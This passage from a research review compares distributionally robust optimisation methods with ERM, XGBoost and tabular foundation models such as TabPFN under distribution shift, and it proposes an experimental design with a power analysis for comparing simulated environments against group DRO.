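|---|---|---|
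| ERM with a neural network | 72.1 | 44.7 |
| XGBoost | 72.9 | 46.0 |
| CVaR DRO | 69.1 | 45.6 |
| Chi-squared DRO | 70.0 | 47.8 |
| KL DRO | 69.0 | 43.2 |

Chi-squared DRO had the highest worst-group score of these methods, but its mean score was about three points below XGBoost's. It beat XGBoost on the worst group in three of the five datasets and lost in two. KL DRO did worse than ERM on both measures. Replacing ERM's neural network with XGBoost improved the worst-group score by 1.4 points and raised the mean, so the type of model again matters about as much as the objective.

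Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN, which are pretrained on many other datasets, are the largest change in model type since the earlier benchmarks. *TabPFN: One Model to Rule Them All?* (2025) found that TabPFN can sometimes beat specialised methods for covariate shift without any adjustment. A pretrained model may come closer to the true P(Y|X), but that doesn't help when P(Y|X) changes.

Research on how these models handle natural shifts is at an early stage. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) tested TabPFN v2 on three TableShift datasets and six settings from WhyShift. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) extended such tests to nine models on three TableShift datasets, and still described their robustness as underexplored.

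Pretrained models can still lose accuracy under shift. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) tested two foundation models, TabPFN v2.5 and TabICL v2, on 14 datasets and classified their losses of accuracy as anything from benign to catastrophic. The tests included natural shifts, such as new hospitals in Camelyon17, and constructed ones, such as Waterbirds. Seven of the datasets contained images or text, which other pretrained networks first converted into numerical features.

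These results fit Taori and colleagues' finding that more diverse training data was the most reliable way to improve robustness on images. For a developer, a stronger pretrained model and a few labelled examples from the target distribution seem better first steps than a new robust objective. Group DRO is still worth trying when the concern is poor performance on a known minority group.

### Simulated environments against group DRO

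None of the papers above that balance performance across simulated environments, including *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, compares this approach with group DRO on a natural shift. The closest evidence comes from Wald and colleagues, who used real environments. Their balancing penalty beat worst-case calibration by seven points on the land-use data. But training with the penalty could change the network's top layers, whereas the worst-case method could only adjust the final outputs, so the difference may not be due to balancing.

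A fair experiment would train the same pretrained model in five ways:

1. ERM on the pooled data.
2. Group DRO with the real environments, such as hospitals, as groups.
3. A balancing penalty across the same real environments.
4. The same penalty across simulated environments, built without using the environment labels.
5. Worst-case training over those simulated environments.

Comparing the second and fourth would show whether simulated environments can replace group labels. Comparing the third and fourth would show how much is lost by simulating the environments, and comparing the fourth and fifth would separate the effect of balancing from the effect of the environments. Each method should be tried with the same number of settings, and results should be reported separately for selection on training data and selection on target data.

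The choice of datasets matters as much as the choice of methods. Camelyon17 would test performance at a new hospital, and CivilComments would test a change in known groups. The shift between New York in 2010 and New York in 2017 would be mostly covariate, while the shift between California and Puerto Rico would be mostly conditional. If training on simulated covariate shifts works for the intended reason, it should help more in New York than in Puerto Rico.

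The experiment would also need many more runs than usual. In WILDS, ERM's accuracy on Camelyon17 had a standard deviation of 6.4 points between runs. If the other methods vary as much and the runs are independent, each method would need about 70 runs for an 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference at the 5% significance level. With five runs each, the difference would have to be about 11 points for the same chance of detection.
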